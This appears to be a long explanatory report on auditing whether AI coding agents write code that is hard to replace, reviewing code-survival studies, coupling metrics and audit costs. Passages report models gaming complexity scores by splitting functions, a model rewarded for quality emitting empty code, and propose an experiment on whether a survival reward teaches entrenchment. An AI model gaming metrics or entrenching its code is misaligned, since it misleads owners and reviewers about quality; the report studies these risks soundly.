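The comparison can detect different things depending on who wrote the baseline. If another copy of the same model wrote it, both versions may contain the same unnecessary lookup, and the work of removing it won't show up in the difference between them. A baseline written by a person would reveal that habit, but the difference would also include every other way agents and people write code differently.

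### The same task on two inheritances

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, came closest to holding all of this fixed. Their experiment, CodeThread, tested whether an agent does worse at a programming task when the code it inherits came from the same model instead of from people. It worked like this:

1. Take a task from an existing benchmark, where someone has to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source project and the project's own tests judge the result.
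2. Delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns, but leave their names and parameters.
3. Have a model write the missing bodies from a description.
4. Keep its version only if it passes every test of the existing behaviour and fails every test for the coming task, which shows that the model restored the old functions without doing the next job early.
5. Give the same model the original task twice, once on its own version and once on the project's human-written code.

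The researchers drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. After they applied the filter in step 4 and dropped some tasks to reduce costs, each model had between about 520 and 750 tasks, of which 406 were common to all four models. The next table shows how many percentage points each model's solve rate on those 406 tasks changed when it built on agent code instead of human code.

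| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7, which fell from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark with the longest edits. The exceptions, Claude's gain of 6.2 points on FeatBench and GPT-5's gain on the multilingual benchmark, each come from a single task. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points also comes from only two tasks. Across the models, scores fell most on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), by an average of 8.2 points, and least on bug fixes, by 4.1.

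Each model had one attempt per version, so luck decided some of the outcomes. Across all tasks, including those that only some models tried, the two versions led to different results 454 times. The model succeeded only on the human code in 292 cases and only on the agent code in 162. If it made no difference who wrote the code, the split should have been close to even, but 292 is about six standard deviations above half. That overstates the certainty a little, because the same tasks recur across models. Since 162 cases went the other way, judging a module by one attempt on each version can be misleading.

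### What predicted the losses

*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a conference abstract on the experiment, also reports larger increases in complexity and verbosity when agents wrote the first version. To test whether this explained the failures, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the cases in which the two versions led to different results. An odds ratio above 1 means that a feature raised the odds that only the human version worked.

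| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited code has more branches | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Inherited code has more nesting | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Inherited code uses more symbols | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 |
| Inherited code has more lines | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| Inherited code treats inputs or errors differently | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Later edit adds more lines on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
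| Task is easier for the other models | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

Changes in how the inherited code handled inputs or errors helped predict which version would fail, but none of the four measures of its size and complexity did. Suppose the shop's exchange rate file is missing. The baseline `rates` raises an error, while another version silently uses yesterday's rates. Both pass the existing tests. If someone later asks for the owner to be warned whenever the file is missing, an agent that writes code to send the warning when the error occurs will succeed with the baseline and fail with the other version. The two versions are equally long and complex, so their complexity metrics would be the same.

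A language model labelled these behavioural differences, which the researchers call drift. One person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48 of them on whether the difference concerned inputs or errors. A second model's labels gave an odds ratio of 1.70, but the whole regression accounts for little of the variation, and most failures remain unexplained.

Among 262 cases where only the human version worked and the agent's first version differed from it in more than style, the later edit left the difference unchanged in 85.9%. But the judging model traced the failed test to the surviving difference in only 20.6% of cases and found no connection in 74.4%.

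The tests may also have helped the human version. The projects' developers wrote them for their own code, so an agent's version could fail a test by differing in behaviour that was never promised, even if it was no worse. The models may have seen the human code in training too, which would make it more familiar to build on. On the other hand, the agents had little room to make poor design decisions, because they filled in an average of 3.5 functions whose parameters were already set, from descriptions that spelled out the steps.

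CodeThread measured extension, not replacement, which is its main limitation for an auditor of `rates`. Extending a module requires understanding its internals and adding to them, whereas someone replacing it can discard the internals but has to account for what other code expects. A module that is very hard to extend can therefore be easy to replace, and a payment module that lets every other module plug into it may be easy to extend but hard to replace. All four models are also out of date, and the experiment had no condition in which people did the later work on agent-written code.

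However, its comparison would estimate *E* if the last step replaced the restored functions instead of adding to them, and the researchers put both replacements back among the same callers.

### Agents that build on their own code

CodeThread covers only two steps. In the benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, agents extend their own programs over more steps, but the comparison with human-written code is looser.

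Its structural erosion score starts by giving every function a mass:

mass = number of separate paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with more than ten paths. A function with 12 paths and 25 lines has a mass of 12 × √25 = 60. Ten small functions with two paths and nine lines each have a mass of 2 × √9 = 6 each, or 60 in total. A program made of these 11 functions has an erosion of 0.5. Erosion rises when agents add the code for each new requirement to a function that is already long. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps.

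| | Agents' programs | 473 open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average share of redundant code | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The repositories do different jobs from the benchmark's programs, and some have two million lines. A "step" in the agents' column is a whole new set of requirements, while in the repositories' column it is the gap between two commits, from a random sample of up to 30 per project. The fivefold difference in speed is therefore not a matched comparison. The difference in level is more persuasive, because it doesn't seem to depend on the sort of repository used for comparison. Hobby projects with under 100 stars (users' bookmarks) averaged 0.33, and famous ones with over 10,000 averaged 0.37.

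The average cost of a step rose 2.2 times from the first to the last. Cost is closer to what an owner cares about, but a program written by people might have become just as expensive to extend, and the later requirements may have been harder. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately did not replace the agent's code with someone else's between steps, because that would have erased the effects of the agent's early decisions. A researcher could turn their test into a matched comparison by keeping the agent's version at, say, the third step, having a person write another that passes the same tests, and giving each version to the same agent for the remaining steps.

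*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human code that matched more closely in function. It used 100 stretches of real project history, averaging 233 days each. Agents started from the old version of the code and had up to 20 rounds to try to pass the tests of the newer one. The baseline was the newer version written by the project's own developers. On the problems that the agents solved, code from all 20 models scored worse than the human code on a maintainability index, although code from 15 of them scored better on a tool that checks surface style.

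That index depends partly on the number of paths through functions, which did not predict later failures in CodeThread. A low score is therefore a poor substitute for having someone do the later work. Tests that break during that work are more direct evidence. Most of the models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

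Survival studies compare agents' code with people's on a much larger scale, in projects that people use. They measure a line's lifetime from when a project accepts it until a later commit changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the researchers stop watching, so their full lifetimes are unknown. These lines are called "censored".

A survival curve shows the share of lines still unchanged at each age. Suppose 100 new lines go into the shop. Ten of them change on day 10. By day 20, observation has ended for 30 others because they joined the code later. Six of the remaining 60 change on day 30. The estimated share that survives past day 30 is

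(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 6/60) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Subtracting the 16 changed lines from the total of 100 would give a survival rate of 84%, but this counts the 30 lines with a short record as if they had lasted.

A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups of lines change at the same age. If 10 of every 10,000 human-written lines still unchanged at a given age change that day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 for agents means that 8 of every 10,000 such agent-written lines do. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer, and a ratio above 1 means that it changes sooner.

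### Three studies that disagree

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared agent and human code from pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) in the same 215 open-source repositories. Agent lines lasted longer than human lines when every pull request had equal weight (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was no longer significant when every line had equal weight.

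A hypothetical repository shows the effect of weighting. One pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that never change. The short-lived share of the code is 91% when measured by lines and 1% when each pull request counts equally. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to an owner who wants to know about typical contributions.

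In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and found no clear difference in how quickly agent and human lines were changed (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). In the raw totals, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged at the end, but agent lines tended to be younger and had had less time to change.

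Agent and human lines had similar lifetimes but changed for different reasons. Bug fixes and other corrections changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The projects also differed enormously. In projects that accepted more contributions without review, agent code tended to change sooner relative to human code in the same project. The ratio of agent to human change rates was roughly 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed contributions. An auditor who compares code from two companies could easily mistake a difference in review practices for a difference between agents.

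Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts, which undo a change and are the closest thing to removal that these studies measure. Within 90 days, reverts had affected 6.1% of merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Devin. Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses rewrites that commit messages don't mention, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file. Tasks were also not randomly assigned to agents, so Codex may have had safer ones.

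The same study shows how adjusting for size can mislead. It measures later activity as follow-up commits per 100 lines changed. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. But the median pull request was 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. At those sizes, three follow-up commits to each would give 0.6 and 5.8, so most of the gap could come from dividing by size.

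### Eighty-eight ways to compare the same code

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues reanalyzed their own data, 854,139 lines in 2,802 pull requests, to test how much their analysis choices affected the results. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, each with a different combination of defensible choices. They varied whether they counted by line, block of lines or pull request, whether they included copied and generated files, and whether they compared code across all projects or only within the same one. They grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together because a developer usually directs them, and put Devin, which takes on whole tasks, in a separate group.

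| Group and comparison | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents, across projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Human-supervised agents, within projects | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Code from the supervised agents tended to last longer than human code. Of the 44 hazard ratios estimated for this group, 42 were below 1, meaning the agent code was changed at a lower rate. When the researchers shuffled the authorship labels 500 times, the shuffled data rarely produced as many results in which agent code lasted longer. The difference came mainly from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same projects (hazard ratio 0.65). The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1, so their code did not clearly differ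 from human code.

The results for Devin depended on whether the analysis treated each line as independent evidence. When it did, 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner. But lines in one project often change together in a single commit, so thousands of lines may carry little more information than one. Allowing for this made the margin of error about 50 times wider in the main comparison. Only three of the 15 results remained, no more than would be expected from shuffled labels.

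A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and hardly any of them changed. Excluding that pull request changed Devin's hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and people's, so a comparison within projects could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more. The 22 verdicts of "no clear difference" don't mean that the two kinds of code last equally long.

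An auditor who tracks line numbers instead of the lines themselves can record changes that never happened. Inserting a line at the top of a file moves every line below it down, which makes them all seem to have changed. In a hand-checked sample, only 35.9% of the changes that such a method recorded were real.

Rahman and colleagues did not clearly replicate the higher rate of corrections that Xia and Miller found. Using a similar design on their own data, they got a hazard ratio for corrections of 0.68 when they identified corrections mainly by keywords in commit messages, and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither ratio was statistically significant. After allowing for the classifiers' errors, they estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed either kind of code fixed a defect.

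The difference between agents' and people's code also varies by project, so a company that checked only its own code could confidently conclude that agents' code changes either less or more than people's. In the repository wandb/weave, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of people's. In lyqht/mini-qr, 73% of agents' lines changed, compared with 1% of people's.

### Who changes agents' code

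In the data of Rahman and colleagues, people made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that changed agent code, so they had chances to replace it. The figure falls to 83.7% if commits that credit an agent as co-author in their messages are counted as the agent's. When an agent changed agent code, it had almost always written that code itself. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed Devin's code, typically within three days. In a sample of 20 such commits, 14 belonged to the original job or to a series of similar jobs.

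Xia and Miller found much more self-maintenance, with agents making nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. They counted lines instead of commits, but agents' share in the other data was under 10% by lines too, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that Xia and Miller chose projects with sustained agent use and followed them until May 2026, five months longer. If so, people's share of this work may be shrinking. An owner could check the project's own history to see who edits each module, because if only the author has ever edited it, nobody else has had to learn its quirks.

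### What a long life can mean

Suppose three pieces of the shop's code have the same survival curve. (The figures are invented.)

| Code | Lines unchanged after a year | Times run per day | Excess hours to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax rounding in `invoices` | 97% | 400 | 0 |
| a voucher page that nothing links to | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| the lookup of earlier sales in `rates` | 97% | 400 | 14 |

The rounding code has lasted because it is correct, the voucher page because nobody has noticed it, and the lookup because removing it is a nuisance. A hazard ratio would be the same for all three, so it can't distinguish these reasons. The auditor needs a usage log to identify the voucher page and a matched replacement to identify the lookup. The older finding that tightly coupled files survive longer also leaves the reason for their survival unclear.

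Short-lived code can also be hard to replace. `rates` and `orders` depend on each other, so a change to one may force an edit to the other. If the shop changes often, these forced edits could shorten the lives of the lines in that loop, making the module look disposable while it becomes harder to replace. This particularly affects studies that end a line's life at its first edit. Rahman and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, in which a block of code counted as changed only when between a quarter and all of its lines had gone. Supervised agents' code still lasted longer, which rules out small edits as the explanation but leaves all three rows of the table possible.

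None of this shows that Copilot's longer-lasting code is entrenched. Developers may give Copilot small, self-contained tasks that rarely need revisiting. Lines in new files and test files also change less, and supervised agents write more of both. The difference remained after adjusting for file type, but the task is harder to adjust for.

### Testing the incentive

All of these comparisons take agents as their developers trained them. If agents' code did cost more to replace than people's, the cause could be almost anything that separates the two. To learn whether a reward for survival makes a model entrench its code, someone has to change the reward and nothing else:

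1. Start with several copies of one model.
2. Train half of them on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests.
3. Train the other half on the same tasks for the same time, with an added reward if the code is still in place after other agents have made a series of changes to the program. Those agents must be free to replace it.
4. Give all the trained models the same new tasks, with no mention of survival.
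5. Have independent rewriters replace the resulting modules without knowing which model wrote them.

The effect of the incentive is then

mean *R*(code from survival-trained models) − mean *R*(code from the other models)

A survival reward could train a model to write clear, correct code that nobody wants to remove. That code would last longer and be no harder to replace. The reward could also produce entrenchment, where the code lasts longer but is harder to replace, even though it does the same job. Both outcomes would look like success if only survival were measured.

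Several copies of each model are necessary because two models can differ by chance even after identical training. A thousand modules from one pair would show only that those two models differ.

A third group of models, trained on a delayed reward that doesn't depend on survival, would help separate the effect of rewarding survival from that of delayed rewards in general. Chen and colleagues score an agent by how many tests pass after each round of later work, and can give later rounds more weight. With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three rounds, equal weights give an average of 0.50, while weights that double each round give 0.63. They use this score to evaluate models, not to train them. Used as a reward, it would favour code that later work can build on, without penalising the agent if that work deleted its code. If only the survival-trained models wrote code that was hard to replace, we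 could attribute this to the survival reward rather than to the delay.

Comparing the models by actual replacements would take much more work than comparing their complexity scores, but the scores may be misleading. Cursor warns that a model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to satisfy such a score, and the CodeThread results suggest that complexity is a weak predictor of later trouble.

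It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. None of the studies above changed a model's reward. The closest published result is Cursor's comparison of two versions of its Composer model. Edits by the improved version persisted more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The drop in complaints is consistent with the edits lasting because they were better, but users can also be happy with an edit that will be hard to remove next year. Cursor could investigate this by having someone else replace a sample of persistent edits from each version.

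## Mistaking central code for entrenched code, and missing real cases

An auditor who ranked the shop's modules by how many others depend on them, directly or indirectly, would put `config` first and `store` second. But in the shop's invented figures, replacing `store` takes hardly more work than its baseline, and most of the excess work is in `rates`, so the ranking would lead the auditor to the wrong module.

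### The missing premise

The mistaken argument goes like this:

1. Many modules depend on this one.
2. A module that many others depend on is expensive to replace.
3. So this module is entrenched.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that *R* is large. The conclusion also needs the premise that the module's function did not require the dependence. This premise is false for `store`, because any database layer would have the same users. For the agent's `rates`, it is false for the four users but true for the call to `orders`. An auditor therefore has to check the premise separately for each dependency.

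The second premise isn't always true either. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2010), in *The Architecture of Complex Systems*, cite their earlier finding that tightly coupled components cost more to maintain. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a study in which classes used by many others changed more slowly than classes that used many others, perhaps because their users made them harder to change. But Taube-Schock (2012), in *Patterns of Change*, examined the histories of a large collection of open-source programs. All of them contained highly coupled code, yet there was rarely good evidence that a change had spread to a large proportion of classes. Two hundred callers add little work to a replacement if they all use an interface that stays the same.

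### Most large programs have a dense core

In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) looked for a core in 1,286 releases of 17 applications, including Linux, the Apache web server and several databases. They defined the core as the largest group of files that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. They called a release "core-periphery" if its core held more than 6% of the files and was at least 1.5 times the size of the next largest such group.

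| Structure | Releases | Applications, by latest release |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant core, over 6% of files | 867 (67%) | 11 |
| Borderline, with a core of 4% to 6% | 319 (25%) | 3 |
| Several large cores | 6 (0.5%) | 1 |
| Hierarchical, with no core above 4% | 94 (7%) | 2 |

The last column is a useful check because 544 of the releases are versions of Linux. Either way, about two thirds have a dominant core. The sample consists of widely used programs whose source code the researchers could get, mostly in C and related languages, so it isn't random, and it predates coding agents. Still, if most successful programs have a dense core, finding a module in the core is weak evidence that anything unusual has happened.

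The same data also suggest that what a program does can't fully explain how tangled its code is. Baldwin and colleagues compared five pairs of programs of similar size and function, one open-source and one commercial. The core held 7.7% of the files in the open-source database and 48.8% in the commercial one. For financial software the figures were 3.4% and 69.6%, and the commercial program had the larger core in all five pairs. They concluded that the differences were "not driven solely by system requirements". They think the differences arise partly because developers who share an office can keep track of tightly connected code by talking to each other, which scattered volunteers can't. Similar programs don't have identical features, so some of the gap may reflect real needs, but probably not all of it.

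Baldwin and colleagues also separate files in the core from "shared" files, which the core uses but which don't use the core. In the agent's version of the shop, `rates` and `orders` form the core, while `store` and `config` are shared. The baseline version has no core. This method distinguishes the loop from the database layer, which fan-in could not do. However, the researchers designed it for systems of more than 300 files.

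### Why designers want many modules to depend on a few

Good design advice often produces high fan-in. In *Stability*, published in The C++ Report, Robert C. Martin, who devised the instability ratio, calls a dependency good if its target is unlikely to change. A package should depend only on packages more stable than itself, and having many users helps make a package stable. If each of the shop's four callers converted currencies itself, nothing would depend on `rates`, but a new rounding rule would need four edits instead of one.

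Martin wants some packages to be easy to change. He recommends that heavily used packages consist mostly of abstract classes, which list operations for other classes to carry out. His example is a program that copies characters from a keyboard to a printer. If the copying code calls an abstract "reader" and "writer", someone can replace the printer with a disk file without changing the copying code. High fan-in on an abstract interface therefore makes the code behind it easier to replace.

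He admits that some packages don't fit the scheme. A database schema is concrete, changes often and has many dependents, so it is painful to change even when it is well designed. A string library is just as concrete and has as many dependents, but it does no harm because it rarely changes. He also warns readers against applying his metrics unconditionally.

Modules also gain users without anyone planning it. Taube-Schock, Walker and Witten, in *Can We Avoid High Coupling?*, studied 97 open-source Java programs and found a few highly coupled parts in every one. Their explanation is that programmers call code they find useful, already know about and trust, and that past use makes all three more likely. A good date function written by an agent will gain callers for the same reasons.

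*Do Design Metrics Capture Developers Perception of Quality?* (2019) examined commits whose messages announced an improvement in design. After commits meant to reduce coupling, fan-out improved significantly, as did a count of the classes that each class is tied to, but fan-in was a poorer guide to the change. *Software systems as complex networks* criticises the rule that programmers should avoid hubs on similar grounds, because using many modules (high fan-out) and having many users (high fan-in) have different consequences.

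### Tools that flag deliberate designs

In *Did JHotDraw Respect the Law of Good Style?*, Speicher (2020) checked JHotDraw, a carefully designed framework for drawing programs, against a strict coupling rule. Roughly, the rule lets code call only its immediate collaborators, not other code reached through them. The framework broke the rule in 1,215 places, but Speicher judged at most 42 of them worth fixing, so about 97% of the warnings were false alarms.

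Speicher chose a strict rule and a well-designed program to find such conflicts, so that rate is not typical. *An Extensive Study on Smell-Aware Bug Localization* (2021) checked 35 warnings of seven kinds from another tool and rejected only four. It mentions parsers (code that reads structured text) as a familiar false alarm, since a parser's job is large and splitting it up may make it harder to understand. The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on the rule, the program and who judges the warnings.

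Birgitta Böckeler, a software developer, describes the same problem with agent-written code in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026). She had AI rebuild an internal dashboard that shows community managers the activity in their chat spaces. An agent also wrote a tool that counts the imports and calls into and out of each file. Böckeler then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to report on the application's modularity using these counts.

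The model flagged two hubs as major problems. One was a factory, code that creates the application's components and connects them, which Böckeler had included on purpose. The other was a schema that the web pages and the server share so that both use the same data format. The model labeled it a "god module", although sharing a schema is common practice. A third finding, a file that exposed everything in its folder to the rest of the program, was at least worth investigating.

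Böckeler next had the same model review the application with a published set of prompts that made it read the code. This time it noticed both hubs and explained what they were for. It also found real problems:

- Three server files contained almost identical code, so any general change would need three edits.
- One page had its own way of calling the server, while two others shared one.
- Every level of the program passed along the same chat space and date range separately. Böckeler had already seen a change to the date range touch more than 40 files.
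- The factory contained a bit of login code that switched to made-up data when a user had not signed in.

The last item matters for an audit of `rates` because the factory had a good reason to be central but still contained something that didn't belong there. Even when a module's purpose justifies its fan-in, its contents still need checking.

Reading the code probably helped, but the second review also used better prompts, and Böckeler can't say which made the difference. When she ran it again with the coupling data, the model mostly used the data to confirm its existing conclusions and pointed out things the tool had missed. It also found a problem the first run had overlooked, though a second run might have found it without the data.

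Her experiment also included rules that limit the length of files and functions. The agent did much useful tidying in response. But on the web pages it also split components into ever smaller ones and passed long lists of properties (the values a component receives from the one above it) down the growing chain. Each component met the length limit, but the connections between them got worse.

This evidence comes from one practitioner and one application, with no comparison group. It can show that these mistakes happen but not how often. Böckeler still thinks the coupling data could help in deciding where to look, for example by reviewing a change more carefully when the file has ten or more callers.

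### Questions that separate the cases

Five questions can help an auditor tell central code from entrenched code. The table applies them to the agent's `rates` and to the shop's database layer. (The answers about tests and history are invented.)

| Question | Agent's `rates` | `store` |
|---|---|---|
| Does a baseline have the same fan-in? | yes, four users | yes, three users |
| Do dependencies point both ways? | yes, with `orders` | no, it uses only `config` |
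| Do callers use the interface or internal details? | `invoices` needs the reused rates, and the export script reads the cache file | they only save and fetch records |
| Is the behaviour documented and tested? | not the reuse of rates | yes |
| Did dependence grow without new function? | yes, `invoices` came to need the reused rates while its job stayed the same | no, `reports` became a user when the owner asked for sales totals |

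On the first question, neither module has too many users. The audit continues, because the excess can be in neighboring code, as it is in the extra modules that reach `orders`.

*Software systems through complex networks science* (2012) treats high fan-in as a sign of reuse and high fan-out as a sign of complexity, and recommends extra care with classes that have a lot of both. Such a class may not be part of a dependency loop. Even if it is, the prevalence of cores suggests that some loops can't be avoided, so the auditor has to check whether the baseline works without the loop.

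The third question goes back to the computer scientist David Parnas, who compared two designs for the same program, as Taube-Schock and colleagues recount. In one, the modules shared variables, so changes could spread between them. In the other, each module had private data and was easier to change. Programmers can answer this question from a project's history if the project is old enough. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), a study of a library of computer-checked mathematics, suggests that if one file imports another and the two have never changed together, that is a sign of a sound interface. If programmers have edited `store` 30 times without touching its callers, those callers probably don't rely on its internals. But the lack of joint changes isn't evidence of a sound interface if nobody has edited `store` at all.

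Missing documentation matters only when a caller relies on the undocumented behaviour, which an auditor can check with a wrapping stub. Code can also gain dependencies because it is useful, so the auditor should find the request that led to each new one before calling it unnecessary.

A database layer can fail these questions too. Suppose `store` returned records in the database vendor's format, and `orders`, `invoices` and `reports` each contained code to unpack them. `store` would still have three users and no loop, but switching databases would mean editing all three. A baseline that returned plain records would avoid those edits, so some of the work of replacing `store` would come from entrenchment.

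No known study has tested how well these five questions work together. The baseline question deserves the most weight because only it addresses what the function requires. The others mainly help explain where an excess comes from.

### Entrenched code that looks loosely coupled

Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms because the tool gives the owner no warning. This happens with the version of `rates` that reads past sales straight from disk, since that read doesn't appear in the matrix.

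Average coupling can hide a large core. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla browser with a large commercial system. A standard measure of direct coupling gave similar averages, 5.39 and 4.86, but the core held 33% of Mozilla's files and only 3.5% of the other system's. They found no pattern in the direct dependencies that reliably revealed a core. The directory structure didn't help either. In one version of Linux, the 118 core files were spread over eight of the ten top-level directories.

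Good design can also hide a dependency. Suppose the agent's `rates` gets today's rate from an abstract "rate source", and a setting decides which source the program uses. This appears to follow Martin's advice, and a tool that reads the source code will find no call from `rates` to `orders`. But if the chosen source searches past sales, and `invoices` can't print without the result, the shop has the same problem as before. The abstract interface makes it easy to plug in another source, but it doesn't ensure that `invoices` will work with that source.

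A dependency graph also doesn't show copied code, because it has no arrow between two copies. If the agent had pasted the conversion code into `refunds`, `rates` would have three users instead of four and would look less central than the baseline. After a replacement, `refunds` would keep using the old rounding rule until someone noticed. The duplicated server code in Böckeler's application is a milder example, and the review that used only coupling data did not report it.

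### When a metric becomes a target

A coupling score is most informative when nobody has tried to improve it. Once people or agents try to improve a score, they can often do so without improving what it is meant to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) observed this with complexity in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. Four models wrote programs, and after each turn that changed code, they received a list of the functions they had just edited that had more than six separate paths. In the control runs, they received only general advice about clean code. On one of the tests, Orlanski and colleagues' SlopCodeBench, structural erosion (a score based on functions with more than ten paths) ranged from about 5% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 70% for GPT-6 Luna with advice alone. With the list, it fell to almost zero for all four models. The researchers detected no change in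 how many hidden tests the programs passed.

Some of this was real simplification. For three of the models, the programs had 14% to 21% fewer branches. But splitting a function in two also lowers the score, even if no branches are removed. To measure this effect, Chapados and colleagues recalculated the scores for both sets of runs, treating every function with a single caller as part of that caller. Only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for the same three models. On a second benchmark, where the models rebuilt Python libraries, between 3% and 46% remained.

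It would be wrong to call the rest cheating. The researchers checked the 20 largest reductions from two of the models by hand, and 17 had divided the code into sensible parts that could be tested separately. But an auditor could no longer use the score to tell the models apart. Haiku and Luna had scored very differently before, and afterwards both were close to zero, whatever differences remained in their code.

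These models only saw a score while they worked, and training a model on a score can have cruder effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a model that researchers rewarded for code quality alone. The model produced empty code, or nothing but comments, because these got the best scores. An empty `rates` would have no dependencies. The researchers' method, in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), also rewards code for working, which prevents this. It would not prevent a dependency that neither the tests nor the analysis can detect.

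An auditor should therefore find out which measures an agent has seen, in training or on the job, and withhold others. Chapados and colleagues withheld several. On SlopCodeBench, the withheld measures mostly improved along with the visible one, which suggests the code really was better. On the library benchmark, the complexity list did not detectably change how much of the code the hidden tests reached.

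The judge should also be independent of the training. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a project in which the model that scored the results had also labelled the training data, and a different judge found smaller gains. The same caution applies to exceptions an agent makes to its rules. Böckeler let her agent raise the limits in her rules when it judged that a change wasn't worthwhile. It often did so for complexity, but suggested good improvements when she pressed it. She found the list of exceptions a good place to start her review.

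## What an audit costs and how to stage it

A company with eight modules could put them all through trial rewrites, but one whose agents have written 1,000 probably can't, so it needs a cheaper way to choose which ones to rewrite.

### From fractions of a cent to hundreds of dollars

Coupling metrics take very little compute. Finding every indirect dependency among 1,000 modules takes at most about a billion simple steps (1,000³), which a laptop can finish in seconds. The tools also work on most codebases. Sas and colleagues ran one on 14,525 repositories, and it completed the analysis for 12,664 (87%).

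Change-impact analysis needs a working copy of the system and a set of tests. If the tests take ten minutes, disabling each of 1,000 modules in turn and rerunning the tests would take about 167 hours of computing. Anthropic's *Pricing*, from autumn 2026, lists a rented container (an isolated environment for running code) at five cents an hour, so the computing would cost about $8. The expensive part is building a test copy that behaves like the real system.

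Trial rewrites cost far more. In the experiment by Sas and colleagues, one attempt to rebuild a small library took about 860 steps, about 300,000 output tokens, and 38 to 40 million input tokens. The input is so large because the agent resends the record of its work to the model at every step, about 46,000 tokens each time.

Most of that record is the same as at the previous step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. The next table prices one rebuild with 40 million input tokens and 300,000 output tokens. The last column assumes that 95% of the input comes from the cache and that the agent pays to store the other 5%. The prices are from autumn 2026 listings by Anthropic (including *Claude Fable 5.2*), OpenAI (*GPT-6 Astra*) and Alibaba Cloud (*qwen3.8-flash*), at an assumed 7 yuan to the dollar.

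| Model | Without a cache | With 95% from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | $4.70 | $1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $166 | $24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $332 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $415 | $78 |

(Fable's figure assumes that storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, as it does for Anthropic's other models.)

These cost estimates assume that each model uses the same number of tokens, but a stronger model might need fewer steps. The cheapest model is also the least useful for an audit, because a version of it struggled even with the visible tests.

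Slow tests can undo the saving from the cache. Anthropic's standard cache expires after five minutes, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a test result has to store its record again. With Opus 5.5 and a record of 46,000 tokens, that step costs 23 cents instead of one cent. A one-hour cache avoids this but costs 60% more to write. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch requests, which don't need an immediate answer. Batches suit single questions, such as whether a listed caller needs an edit, but not an agent whose next step depends on the last result.

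A module like `rates` is much smaller than a library. If the agent's record grows steadily, a job with a tenth as many steps needs about a hundredth of the input. Patel and colleagues, whose tasks each involved a handful of functions, capped every attempt at $3 and 250 steps. A reasonable budget for one rewrite is $3 for a module and $24 for a small library.

A spending cap can also hide entrenchment. Suppose replacing the agent's version would cost $5 and replacing the baseline would cost $3.50. With a $3 cap, both attempts stop at $3, so their recorded costs are the same. The auditor should record the cost of each capped attempt as "at least $3" and raise the cap if many attempts reach it.

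### Specifications, data and staff time

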